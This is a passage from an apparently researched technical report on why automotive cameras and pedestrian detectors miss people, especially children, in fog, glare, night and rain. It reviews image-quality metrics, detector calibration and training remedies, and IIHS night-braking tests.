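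Glare also affects parts of the image far from the light source, because dust on the glass and reflections inside the lens spread stray light over the picture. This effect is called veiling glare. If a coat sends 500 photons to each pixel and the road behind it sends 1,000, the difference of 500 is 13 times the noise of 39. If veiling glare adds 10,000 photons to every pixel, the difference stays at 500 but the noise rises to 147, so the difference is only 3.4 times the noise.

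The IEEE white paper includes two frames taken through a dirty windscreen as a car enters a tunnel. In the first, sunlit dust almost hides the vehicle ahead. In the second, milliseconds later, the tunnel shades the windscreen and the vehicle is clearly visible. The dirt was the same in both frames, which suggests that a windscreen can pass an inspection in the shade and still obscure the camera's view in low sun.

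Light from a strong source can also bounce between lens surfaces and produce ghost images. Processing that brightens dark areas brightens these ghosts too. In the image from a camera that replaces a rear-view mirror, one vehicle may appear to have two or three pairs of headlights.

### Water, dirt and poor focus

Light from each point in the scene enters through the whole aperture, so a small speck on the glass usually dims part of the picture without hiding anything. On the 9-millimetre aperture that Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled, a speck 2 millimetres across blocks about 5% of the light from the points behind it. If the aperture is only 2 millimetres wide, the same speck can block all of that light. Small cameras low on the bodywork are especially vulnerable because they have narrow apertures, are exposed to spray and have no windscreen wiper.

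A raindrop on the lens bends the light that passes through it. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (Kaur, Karmakar and Imran, 2026) lists blur and distortion among the effects. Light from the child may still reach the sensor, but it lands on the wrong pixels and mixes with light from other parts of the scene. If the drop covers only part of the aperture, the sensor records a smeared image on top of a sharp one.

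Defocus spreads light in a similar way. Car cameras generally have a fixed focus, set at assembly, which must hold in both frost and summer heat. In the camera that Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled, moving the sensor 20 micrometres out of focus would spread each distant point over about three pixels. A smaller aperture would reduce this blur but let in less light, so a lens built for darkness tends to be more sensitive to focusing errors.

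### Flickering LED lights

Many LED lamps control their brightness by switching on and off rapidly. According to IEEE, most people see a steady light above about 90 pulses a second. But a camera's exposure in daylight can be short enough to fall entirely between two pulses. If a traffic light pulses 100 times a second and is on for 1 millisecond each time, a 1-millisecond exposure overlaps with a pulse in only about 20% of frames, and the lamp looks off in the rest.

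The camera's frame rate determines whether these gaps occur one at a time or in long runs. A lamp that pulses 90 times a second completes exactly three cycles between the frames of a camera running at 30 frames a second, so if the camera misses the pulse once, it may keep missing it for many frames. Exposing each frame for at least as long as the time between pulses solves the problem but can saturate the image in a sunlit scene.

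Pulsed street lights and headlamps can also affect the image of a child. The flicker appears as dark bands across the picture if the sensor exposes its rows one after another, and as varying brightness between frames if it exposes all rows together. Long exposures at night smooth out much of the flicker, because 20 milliseconds covers two full cycles of a lamp that pulses 100 times a second. *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes separate measures for how strongly a lamp flickers in the recording, whether the camera can distinguish the lamp from its background, and how well the camera suppresses the flicker.

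### Compression and image processing

JPEG compression discards some of the information that the sensor captured. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely or drops them. The child at 60 metres is less than four blocks tall and about one block wide, so fine patterns make up much of her outline.

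Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, used JPEG compression to shrink 2,126 road images to between a sixth and a sixtieth of their original size. They also tried a neural network that replaces patches of the image with entries from a learned codebook. At its strongest setting, the network made the files 439 times smaller. Such a network learns to produce realistic pictures, so its output can look sharp where it differs from the original. Across all the alterations they tested, including computer-generated copies of the scenes, detection of small objects worsened most.

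Steinhauser and colleagues used the detector's output on the original image as the reference, without checking whether it was correct. A false alarm that disappears after compression therefore counts as a deviation, just as a newly missed object does. This suits their purpose because engineers often test perception software on compressed recordings and need to know whether the software would have behaved the same way in the car. The difference between the recording and the live image raised a similar doubt in the Tempe investigation.

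The image signal processor can also obscure people, especially when it adjusts different parts of the picture separately. *CD2* (2019) shows a street scene in which contrast enhancement makes the pedestrians hard to see. If a processor inside the camera makes such a change and then rounds or compresses the result, the car's central computer cannot recover the original values.

### What software can restore

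Software can reverse a change to an image if the change is known exactly and has not merged different values into one. For example, calibration can correct the fixed distortion of a lens or the small shift that a windscreen causes.

Software can restore the appearance of an image degraded by fog, glare or blur, but not its original signal-to-noise ratio. In the fog example above, the coat and the wall differed by 11 levels. If each pixel has noise of 2 levels, the difference is 5.6 times the noise. If the distance and the density of the fog are known, software can subtract the fog's light and multiply the rest by 4.5, which brings the difference back to 50. But this also raises the noise to 9, so the ratio stays at 5.6, compared with 25 in clear air. The correction may still help a detector trained on clear images, since the child's contrast looks normal again.

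Noise filters average neighbouring pixels or use patterns learned from other pictures. Averaging works well on a large, plain area such as a coat, but it can blend a child only a few pixels wide into the background. Kaur and colleagues write that most filters suit particular kinds of noise and can remove useful detail along with it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard methods for cleaning up degraded images for a driving model, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. Kaur and colleagues prefer to discard poor images, which is reasonable when preparing a dataset, but a moving car still has to detect what is in front of it when its images are poor.

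Processing a single frame cannot recover light that never reached the sensor or detail that saturation erased. It cannot reveal a child hidden by mud on the camera, a pale coat lost against a white sky, or a lamp that was off during the exposure. A neural network can fill the gap with plausible content, but on most roads the most plausible content is an empty road. The missing information can only come from another frame, another camera or another kind of sensor.

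### Measuring image quality for a detector

*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) argues that an imaging system should be judged by how well it serves its task, which for a car camera includes detecting objects. People usually judge photographs by how pleasant they look, and the two standards can conflict. IEEE's white paper compares two pictures of the same night scene, one grainy and the other smoother, with stronger contrast between bright and dark areas. The smoother picture is more pleasant, but the grainy one shows more detail and makes objects easier to tell apart. A camera that serves both a driver's display and a detector has to compromise, unless the detector gets its own version of the image.

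IEEE began its P2020 project in 2016 because carmakers and suppliers had no consistent way to specify image quality. The resulting standard, IEEE 2020-2024, appeared in March 2025 and sets out objective test methods for automotive cameras (IEEE, 2025). The standard covers flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (how well fine detail survives), flicker and contrast, according to *IEEE 2020* by Imatest, a test-equipment company that helped write it. IEEE has also authorised further work that includes the effects of installing a camera in a vehicle, where it may sit behind a windscreen.

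The contrast measures grew out of contrast detection probability (CDP), which Geese, Seger and Paolillo, in *Detection Probabilities*, proposed because most existing measures of components did not predict how the whole system would perform. An engineer photographs two grey patches of known contrast, compares pixels from one with pixels from the other, and counts how often the measured contrast falls within a chosen margin of the true value:

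CDP = P[*C*·(1 − *δ*) ≤ *C*measured ≤ *C*·(1 + *δ*)]

One common definition of contrast is the difference between the two brightnesses divided by their sum. For patches that differ by 20%, as in the earlier coat example, the contrast is about 0.09. If the margin *δ* is 10% and shot noise is the only noise, CDP rises with the amount of light as follows.

| Average photons per pixel in the two patches | CDP |
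|---|---|
| 100 and 120 | 11% |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | 33% |
| 10,000 and 12,000 | 82% |

A CDP of 11% does not mean that a detector finds 11% of children, because CDP compares single pixels, while a detector can combine the hundreds or thousands that a child covers. CDP also measures whether the camera reproduces contrast accurately, which is not quite the same as whether an object is visible. In dense fog at 50 metres, for example, 22% of the contrast remains, which is far outside a 10% margin, but a detector might still find the child. Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors* uses the newer name "contrast transfer accuracy", which describes the measure better.

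In *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*, Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2023) used about 7,000 simulated images of number plates, with varying brightness and contrast, to test how well CDP predicts the performance of plate-reading software. The correlation between CDP and the share of plates read correctly was above 0.8 for larger characters but lower for small characters in noisy images. Because CDP doesn't account for blur or object size, they also tested a chart with progressively finer patterns, which reflects both. The software had each plate's location in advance, whereas a detector has to find the child first.

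Klein and colleagues also compared CDP with the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average contrast divided by its variation. CDP matched the number-plate results better, but it stops distinguishing between cameras once it reaches 100%. *Contrast Signal to Noise Ratio* (Jenkin, 2021) shows that the ratio still provides information at that point. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Detectability Index and Contrast Detection Probability* (Jenkin, 2019), used an imaging model and found that CDP could roughly rank cameras under certain conditions but failed to track detection performance for targets darker than their background, such as a child in a dark coat on a pale road.

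## Why detectors miss people in degraded images

A person can often see a pedestrian in a foggy or grainy image when a detector cannot. Fog and noise destroy some of the information in an image and make the rest look different from the images the detector was trained on. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. More training can reduce the effects of this shift, but it cannot restore the lost information.

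### How a person drops out of the output

Engineers train a detector on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. An algorithm adjusts the network's millions of weights until the network's boxes match the human ones. The first layers come to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, perhaps a pair of legs or a head above shoulders. These patterns, called features, are learned from the training images rather than programmed by hand. If most of those images show clear days, the network ends up with features that work on clear days, such as crisp outlines and a shadow under the feet.

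In fog, the edge of a coat has less contrast, so the detector's features respond to it more weakly. Blur and raindrops change the shape of the edge, so different features may respond instead. Noise adds thousands of small edges that aren't part of any object.

The last layer combines the responses into a sum *z* and typically converts it into a confidence score with the logistic function, *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A toy detector with *z* = 6*c* − 3, where *c* is the share of contrast that remains, illustrates how the dense fog of the previous section affects the score for a child.

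| Distance in dense fog | Contrast remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (clear air) | 100% | 0.95 |
| 10 m | 74% | 0.81 |
| 20 m | 55% | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 22% | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the toy detector reports the child at 20 metres but not at 50, where the planner receives the same list as for an empty road. The score reaches 0.5 at 23 metres. A car at 30 mph needs 19.5 metres to stop on a dry road, so it has about a quarter of a second to spare.

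Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, observed a similar pattern in a detector for small drones. They added ten levels of artificial fog to clear video frames, so the drones and their labels stayed the same. The detector, trained only on clear images, found 92% of the drones in clear frames and 38% at the third level. From about the fifth level, it made no correct detections with high confidence. The correct boxes that remained fitted the drones as well as before, with an average IoU of about 0.75 at every level. (This average leaves out any box too far off to count as a hit, so it can't rule out that fog displaced some of them.)

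About 70% of the total loss in average precision had occurred by the third level of fog. A test that compares only clear air with thick fog would not show how early this loss occurs. The exact levels don't apply to roads, however, because the artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture rather than where the scene was farthest away.

When scores fall in degraded images, lowering the threshold recovers some missed objects but adds false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preprint on work still in progress. They set the threshold of a detector called YOLOv8x so that it missed at most about 20% of vehicles, two-wheelers and people on clear days. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Thresholds chosen for night brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A tracker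 would discard many of these, but a car could hardly drive with dozens of false objects in every frame. Lowering the threshold further would still not find everyone, since 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even when the researchers kept every candidate that scored above 0.001.

### From artificial corruption to real weather

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a test for networks that name the main object in a photograph. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial rescue images, credits ImageNet-C with establishing the practice of testing on a fixed set of artificial corruptions at graded severities. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues extended this practice to detectors and driving scenes in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), and released software that can corrupt any image.

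Artificially corrupting an image allows an exact comparison, because the original and corrupted versions show the same people in the same places. But a filter that treats the image as flat ignores distance, which determines how much fog lies in front of each object. *AegisBench* reports that a later benchmark, 3D Common Corruptions, accounted for the scene's geometry and exposed failures that flat filters had missed.

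Newer detectors still have this problem. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on everyday photographs, and all four steadily lost accuracy as the images were made more corrupted. Corruptions from robustness benchmarks, which are designed to disrupt the picture's structure, generally reduced accuracy more than distortions that imitate plausible variations in image quality. How robust a detector appears can therefore depend on which corruptions a benchmark uses.

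In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving video. They then tested the detectors, without adapting them, on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC, a collection recorded in Switzerland. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which processes an image in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

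Average precision over four classes (cars, buses, trucks and people) fell the most at night, by 50% to 63% (DETR had the largest drop, at 62.90%). It fell by 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. For people alone, it fell by 35% to 49% at night, 21% to 27% in rain, 9% to 13% in fog and 1% to 11% in snow.

The 62.90% figure is a poor guide to how many people a car would miss. It weights all four classes equally, although the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. DETR's scores for those two classes fell by almost 90%, while its score for people fell by 49%. DETR was also weak in clear weather, when its average precision for people was 0.19, compared with 0.64 for YOLO11m, perhaps because the training settings shared by all five detectors did not suit it.

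Recall and precision for people say more about misses.

| Detector | Recall, clear day | Recall, night | Precision, clear day | Precision, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| YOLO11m | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| DETR | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

At night, precision changed by no more than four percentage points, while recall fell by between 34% and 44% of its daytime value. A box around a person was about as likely to be correct at night as by day, but the detectors produced far fewer boxes. Taylor and colleagues cite a similar result by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a Faster R-CNN detector on one set of driving images and tested it on another. It missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of its detections were false.

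Fog barely affected detection in Mahin and colleagues' results, which seems to contradict the collapse in the drone study. The difference may arise because real fog hides distant objects and spares near ones, whereas the drone study's artificial fog did not vary with the drones' distance. The fog images may also contain easier scenes. All five detectors did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, which is unlikely to be an effect of fog, though there were only 23 buses.

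Other results also come from small samples. The fog, snow and night sets have just under 500 images each, and the rain set has 1,661. The fog set includes 238 people, so a recall of 0.45 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, even if each person is treated as an independent trial. The clear and degraded images also come from different countries and cameras, so the drops do not measure the effect of weather alone. A better comparison would use the same streets in good and bad conditions.

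The study also gives the detectors a harder task than most deployed systems face, because a company that plans to drive at night will train on night images. Its results are best read as a warning about conditions missing from the training data. Every training set lacks some conditions, because light, weather, dirt and road users combine in more ways than anyone can photograph.

### Why a detector can be confident and wrong

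A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Training fits the scores to the training images, and they may not hold for other images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changing conditions, describes both overconfident detectors, which give high scores to wrong boxes, and underconfident ones, which give low scores to correct boxes. A bush in fog that triggers the features for a pedestrian gets a high score because the network has no separate measure of how unfamiliar the image is.

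Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch in one number. Researchers sort the boxes into bins by score, and for each bin take the difference between the average score and the share of boxes that are correct. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of boxes:

ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

Mahin and colleagues found that DETR's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, while Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. The error of the three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly lower in bad weather than in good. The researchers conclude that the YOLO scores remain reliable.

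That conclusion may be too generous, because a low average error can hide serious overconfidence. For example, a detector might output 1,000 boxes and give 950 of them a score of 0.01. If 1% of those are correct, they contribute no error. If it gives the other 50 a score of 0.9 but only 30 are correct, the gap for those boxes is 30 percentage points. The ECE is then 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, about the same as the YOLO detectors' error at night, even though the scores are badly wrong for the boxes that would make a car brake. Mahin and colleagues do not report how many low-scoring boxes they counted, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened. The calculation also leaves out missed people, because only reported boxes have scores.

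Other studies also found that calibration worsens when conditions change. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on simulated streets was much worse calibrated on real streets than one trained on real streets. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) varied a detector's training images to prepare it for new conditions. Variation alone improved detection in unfamiliar conditions but worsened calibration and produced more high-confidence false alarms. Adding a step that aligned the network's outputs across the varied images improved both detection and calibration.

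Underconfidence causes misses. Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the probability *p* that each box contains a real object. If one miss is as bad as *λ* false alarms, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is *λp* from dropping a box and 1 − *p* from keeping it. The software should therefore keep every box with *p* of at least 1/(1 + *λ*), which is 9.1% for *λ* = 10. The estimates were accurate on ordinary driving images, but in real fog, 17% of the boxes with estimates near that cut-off contained a real object. In fog, the rule therefore discards boxes just below the cut-off that are worth keeping.

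Engineers can recalibrate the scores if they have labelled images from the new condition. Taylor and colleagues review work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration cut the calibration error on artificially foggy street scenes from 18.5 to 10.0 on a scale of 100. The fog still made the boxes less accurate. Recalibration only changes the scores of boxes the detector has drawn, so it cannot add a box for a person the detector missed.

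### A driving model that explains itself

Some newer driving systems have no separate detector whose misses engineers can count. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces a planned path and a written reason for it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. Besides the two levels of fog described in the previous section, they added four levels of random noise and made the images darker or brighter. The path error in the table is the average distance between the planned path and the one the car actually took over the next 6.4 seconds.

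| Change to the images | Explanations that changed | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.00 m |
| mildest noise | 18% | 2.01 m |
| light fog | 17% | 2.06 m |
| brightness × 1.6 | 32% | 2.06 m |
| brightness × 0.4 | 39% | 2.06 m |
| dense fog | 34% | 2.09 m |
| strongest noise | 53% | 2.30 m |

The average path got only slightly worse, but some explanations changed in ways that matter for safety. In one scene, the model's initial plan was to keep back from a vehicle directly ahead. With the strongest noise, its plan was to continue in its lane because nothing needed attention. Its reasoning no longer included the vehicle, much as a detector's list can omit a person. The wording was just as assured, and across all the scenes, the model's statements that the lane ahead was clear had practically the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted.

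When the explanation changed, the path changed by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures aren't directly comparable with the path error of about two metres, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj add up the squared differences over all 64 points of the path and take the square root. Spread evenly over the points, 21.8 metres comes to about 2.7 metres each, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A shift of 2.7 metres could still put a car in the next lane. But the paper counts any total above 5 metres as unsafe, which is about 0.6 metres per point, so its warning that such deviations are enough to cross several lanes seems overstated.

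The link between explanations and paths is a correlation, and the researchers note that both may depend on the same damaged internal signals. They tested each scene in isolation, so the model's plan never affected its later inputs. They did not count missed pedestrians.

### Training on degraded images

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to include degraded images in the training set. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second drone detector on equal parts of clear and artificially foggy images and compared it with the one trained only on clear images. The scores are a strict form of average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The original detector scored 0.567 in clear air, so the table also shows how much of its loss in fog the extra training recovered.

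| Fog level (of 10) | Trained on clear images | Trained on both | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 67% |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.314 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 13% |

In light and moderate fog, training on foggy images recovered about two thirds of the lost detection performance, so most of the loss came from a lack of such images in the original training rather than from missing information. In the thickest fog, the same training recovered little, probably because too little contrast remained for any detector of this kind to find people.

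On clear images, the detector trained on both scored 0.515 instead of 0.567, a loss of 9.1%. Its recall fell from 0.919 to 0.896, so the share of drones it missed rose from 8.1% to 10.4%, an increase of more than a quarter. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a study by Mai and colleagues in which a detector that combines a camera with lidar had a similar loss of 8.2%. Since most driving takes place in reasonable visibility, a small increase in misses there could outweigh a large improvement in fog. A larger network or more training images might reduce this loss, but the drone study used the same architecture for both detectors and did not test this.

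The gains are probably smaller on real fog, because the drone detector was trained and tested on fog generated with the same formula. Earlier results listed by Taylor and colleagues suggest the same. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a detector further on artificial fog and raised its average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 (out of 100) on a set of only 33 real foggy images. On artificial fog, two methods that also used unlabelled foggy images for training gained about 9 and 19 points. The detectors and test sets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

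### Adapting to new conditions

Labelling people in foggy images is slow, and annotators may miss people in the foggiest ones. Domain adaptation is meant to make these labels unnecessary. In one common method, a second network is trained to classify images as clear or foggy from the detector's features, and the detector is trained until the second network can no longer distinguish the two. The features should then respond to a person the same way in both conditions, but the method doesn't check that they still respond to every person.

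Another method trains the detector on the new images, using its own confident detections as labels. The calibration problem makes these labels unreliable. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, confident mistakes can enter the training set and lead to more mistakes, while correct detections with low scores are left out. If the detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the image then trains it to treat that pedestrian as background.

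In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) adapted planning networks to images with artificial darkness and motion blur. For blurred images, ordinary further training with the correct paths cut the rate of predicted collisions from 0.369% to 0.118%. For dark images, it brought the planned paths closer to the correct ones but raised the collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. With about 6,000 test samples, that is roughly nine collisions against fourteen, so the increase could be chance. Still, the result shows that a planner can improve on the measure used to train it without becoming safer. Their own method compares each scene with a library of learned driving situations to guide the adaptation. Without any correct paths for the degraded images, its collision rate was 0.098% in the dark and 0.146% with blur.

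Adapting a detector to artificial conditions may also fail to help in real ones. In an early test by Taylor and colleagues, DA-Detect, a detector its developers had adapted with artificial fog and rain, scored 20.4 on real fog photographs. The comparison detector, apparently unadapted, scored 21.4.

### Restoring the image first

Restoration tries to make the degraded image look like a clear one without changing the detector. It cannot recover lost information, as the previous section explained, but it can reduce distribution shift by returning contrast and colour to the range the network was trained on.

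The result depends on what the restoration software is designed to optimise. Software designed to minimise the average error per pixel can erase a distant child. At 60 metres, the child in the earlier example covers about 300 of the two million pixels in a frame, so replacing her with road would barely change the average. Software designed to produce realistic pictures can also make the opposite error, sharpening a patch of haze into something that looks like a person. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite work by Kumar and Chadha in which removing haze improved detection in fog but worsened it on clear images, because the processing introduced artefacts and false alarms.

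Training the restoration step and the detector together gives the software a better target, because erasing a labelled person then counts as an error. Liu and colleagues did this with a network that chooses the strength of defogging, colour and sharpening filters for each image. Taylor and colleagues report that the combination raised average precision on real foggy images from 28.8 to 37.1. The same detector reached 30.8 when trained on the same images without the filters, so most of the gain came from the filters.

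Switching restoration on only in bad conditions might avoid the harm to clear images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested their six simple filters separately on mildly and severely disturbed paths. Measured over the whole path as before, the filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been above 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. They sensibly recommend against filtering every image, but the figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two groups. If the researchers grouped the scenes by their deviation without a filter, the most extreme cases would tend to move towards the average after any change to the image, even a useless one. A car would also have to judge how badly an image is degraded without a clean copy for comparison.

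## Which people are missed most often

A detector's average score can hide large differences between groups of people. Children make up so few of the pedestrians in typical test images that a detector could miss nearly half of the children with little effect on its overall recall.

### Why children are harder to detect

At the same distance, a child 1.2 metres tall covers less than half as many pixels as an adult of 1.75 metres. The usual scoring rule is also stricter for small boxes. If a detector places its box seven pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.62 for an adult 30 pixels wide, which counts as a hit, but 0.48 for a child 20 pixels wide, which counts as a miss. Some of the measured gap between adults and children may therefore come from the scoring rather than from the detector failing to find children.

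Parked cars hide children more completely than adults. A saloon is roughly 1.45 metres high, so an adult's head usually shows above the roof before the adult steps into the road. If the detector recognises the head, the tracker can start estimating the adult's speed. A child behind the same car is invisible until she steps out from behind it.

A child may also run into the road. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph will pass one metre from a parked van. An adult walking at 1.4 m/s takes 0.7 seconds to cross that metre, and a child running at 3 m/s takes 0.33 seconds. If the car reaches the pedestrian just as they enter its path, it was 9.6 metres away when the adult came into view but 4.5 metres away when the child did. With the half-second delay assumed earlier, the car would not have started to brake for the child.

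Driving datasets also contain few children. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) labelled pedestrians by age in four collections of street images for *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, and counted 591 children and 19,524 adults, so about 3% were children. These were test images, but the training images from the same collections probably have a similar mix. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so it puts little weight on a group this small. Halving a miss rate of 44% among children would lower the overall miss rate by less than one percentage point.

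### Adults and children in eight detectors

The 8,311 images came from CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Li and colleagues ran eight published detectors on them, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, and counted a person as detected only if the IoU was above 0.5. They later revised the study and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The figures below come from the revision unless attributed to the first version.

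On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. At night they missed 63.20% and 37.72%, although EuroCity-Night, the only dataset recorded entirely at night, includes just 68 children. The miss rate for all pedestrians together would be about 24.3%, almost the same as for adults alone.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 26% |
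| Cascade R-CNN | 5% | 27% |
| YOLOX | 13% | 42% |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 44% |
| MGAN | 33% | 47% |
| ALFNet | 36% | 53% |
| CSP | 38% | 50% |
| PRNet | 44% | 61% |

The detectors that missed the fewest people overall had the largest relative gap in miss rates between children and adults. Faster R-CNN's miss rate was five times as high for children as for adults, while PRNet's was 1.4 times as high. Better overall detection doesn't seem to make children as likely to be detected as adults. The ranking of detectors by overall miss rate is less certain, because Li and colleagues did not calculate false-alarm rates. Faster R-CNN's low precision in the weather tests by Mahin and colleagues suggests that it finds more people partly by reporting more boxes.

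The adults in the table are a random 80% of those in the study. Li and colleagues also drew samples of 60%, 40% and 20% to check whether the large number of adults had distorted the result, and the gap hardly changed. This rules out the mix of adults and children in the test images as the cause. The researchers did not retrain the detectors, so they could not tell whether a shortage of children in the training images caused the gap.

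The researchers attribute the gap to size, since the boxes around children and the boxes around missed pedestrians both tended to be small. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would test this more directly. They also left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. With the 1,500-pixel lens from the earlier examples, a child more than 36 metres away is less than 50 pixels tall. The results therefore cover children in fairly plain view, not a child coming out from behind a parked car, and the gap on a real street could well be wider.

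### Skin tone

In the study's first version, the average miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians was 7.52 percentage points higher than for light-skinned ones. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised this result and attributed it largely to training images that show more light-skinned people. In the revised version, the gap was 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant.

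The original gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, whose miss rates were about 30 points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians. For the other six detectors, the average difference was only 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had the same miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, which would be an odd coincidence for two different networks. In the revision, neither detector missed more than about 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians at any level of image contrast. A mistake in processing the output of those two detectors probably caused the original gap.

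Skin tone could still have a small effect. Only BDD100K had skin-tone labels, for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. If a detector misses about 30% of pedestrians, these samples are too small to rule out a difference of three or four percentage points in either direction. Earlier work on skin tone by Wilson and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, also used a single dataset.

### Contrast and rain

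Li and colleagues also divided the images into three groups by contrast. The table shows what share of each group of people the eight detectors missed on average.

| People | Lowest contrast | Middle | Highest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Children | 44% | 44% | 42% |
| Light-skinned | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Dark-skinned | 44% | 30% | 27% |

Low contrast increased the miss rate about equally for light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, though the lowest-contrast group included only 46 dark-skinned people, judging by the percentages. Miss rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points at every contrast level.

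Contrast made surprisingly little difference to how many children the detectors missed, probably because the researchers measured it over the whole picture. A street with bright lamps and a black road has high contrast by this measure, even if a child in a dark coat hardly differs from the road behind her.

Rain increased the average miss rate from 18% to 29% for adults and from 39% to 51% for children, so the gap between them stayed at about 21 points. Li and colleagues suggest that rain might reduce the bias, because the difference was no longer statistically significant for three of the detectors. But judging from the percentages, the rainy images contained only about 20 children, which is too few to confirm even a large difference.

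### Night tests with whole cars

Research detectors are only a rough guide to how production cars perform, because production cars add tracking, their own training data and rules for when to brake. A track test measures all of these together. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tests automatic emergency braking by driving cars towards pedestrian dummies. These systems brake only when a collision is imminent, and the human remains the driver.

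Pedestrian crash prevention systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested whether more light or more conspicuous clothing would help three 2023 car models brake for pedestrians at night. Each car drove at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit, or lit to 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux.

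The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and the Subaru Forester in 2%, which was a single collision. That suggests the Subaru made about 50 runs. If the other two cars made as many, the Honda hit the dummy about 42 times and the Mazda about 44. The next table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed on average with low beams. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

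| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

With the dummy in black and no other lighting, high beams raised the Honda's average speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. The Honda would still have hit the dummy at about 15 mph.

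The 50 runs covered 13 combinations of clothing and lighting, with about four runs for each, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. But neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with the reflective strips, which is hard to dismiss as chance because there were four runs at each of three light levels.

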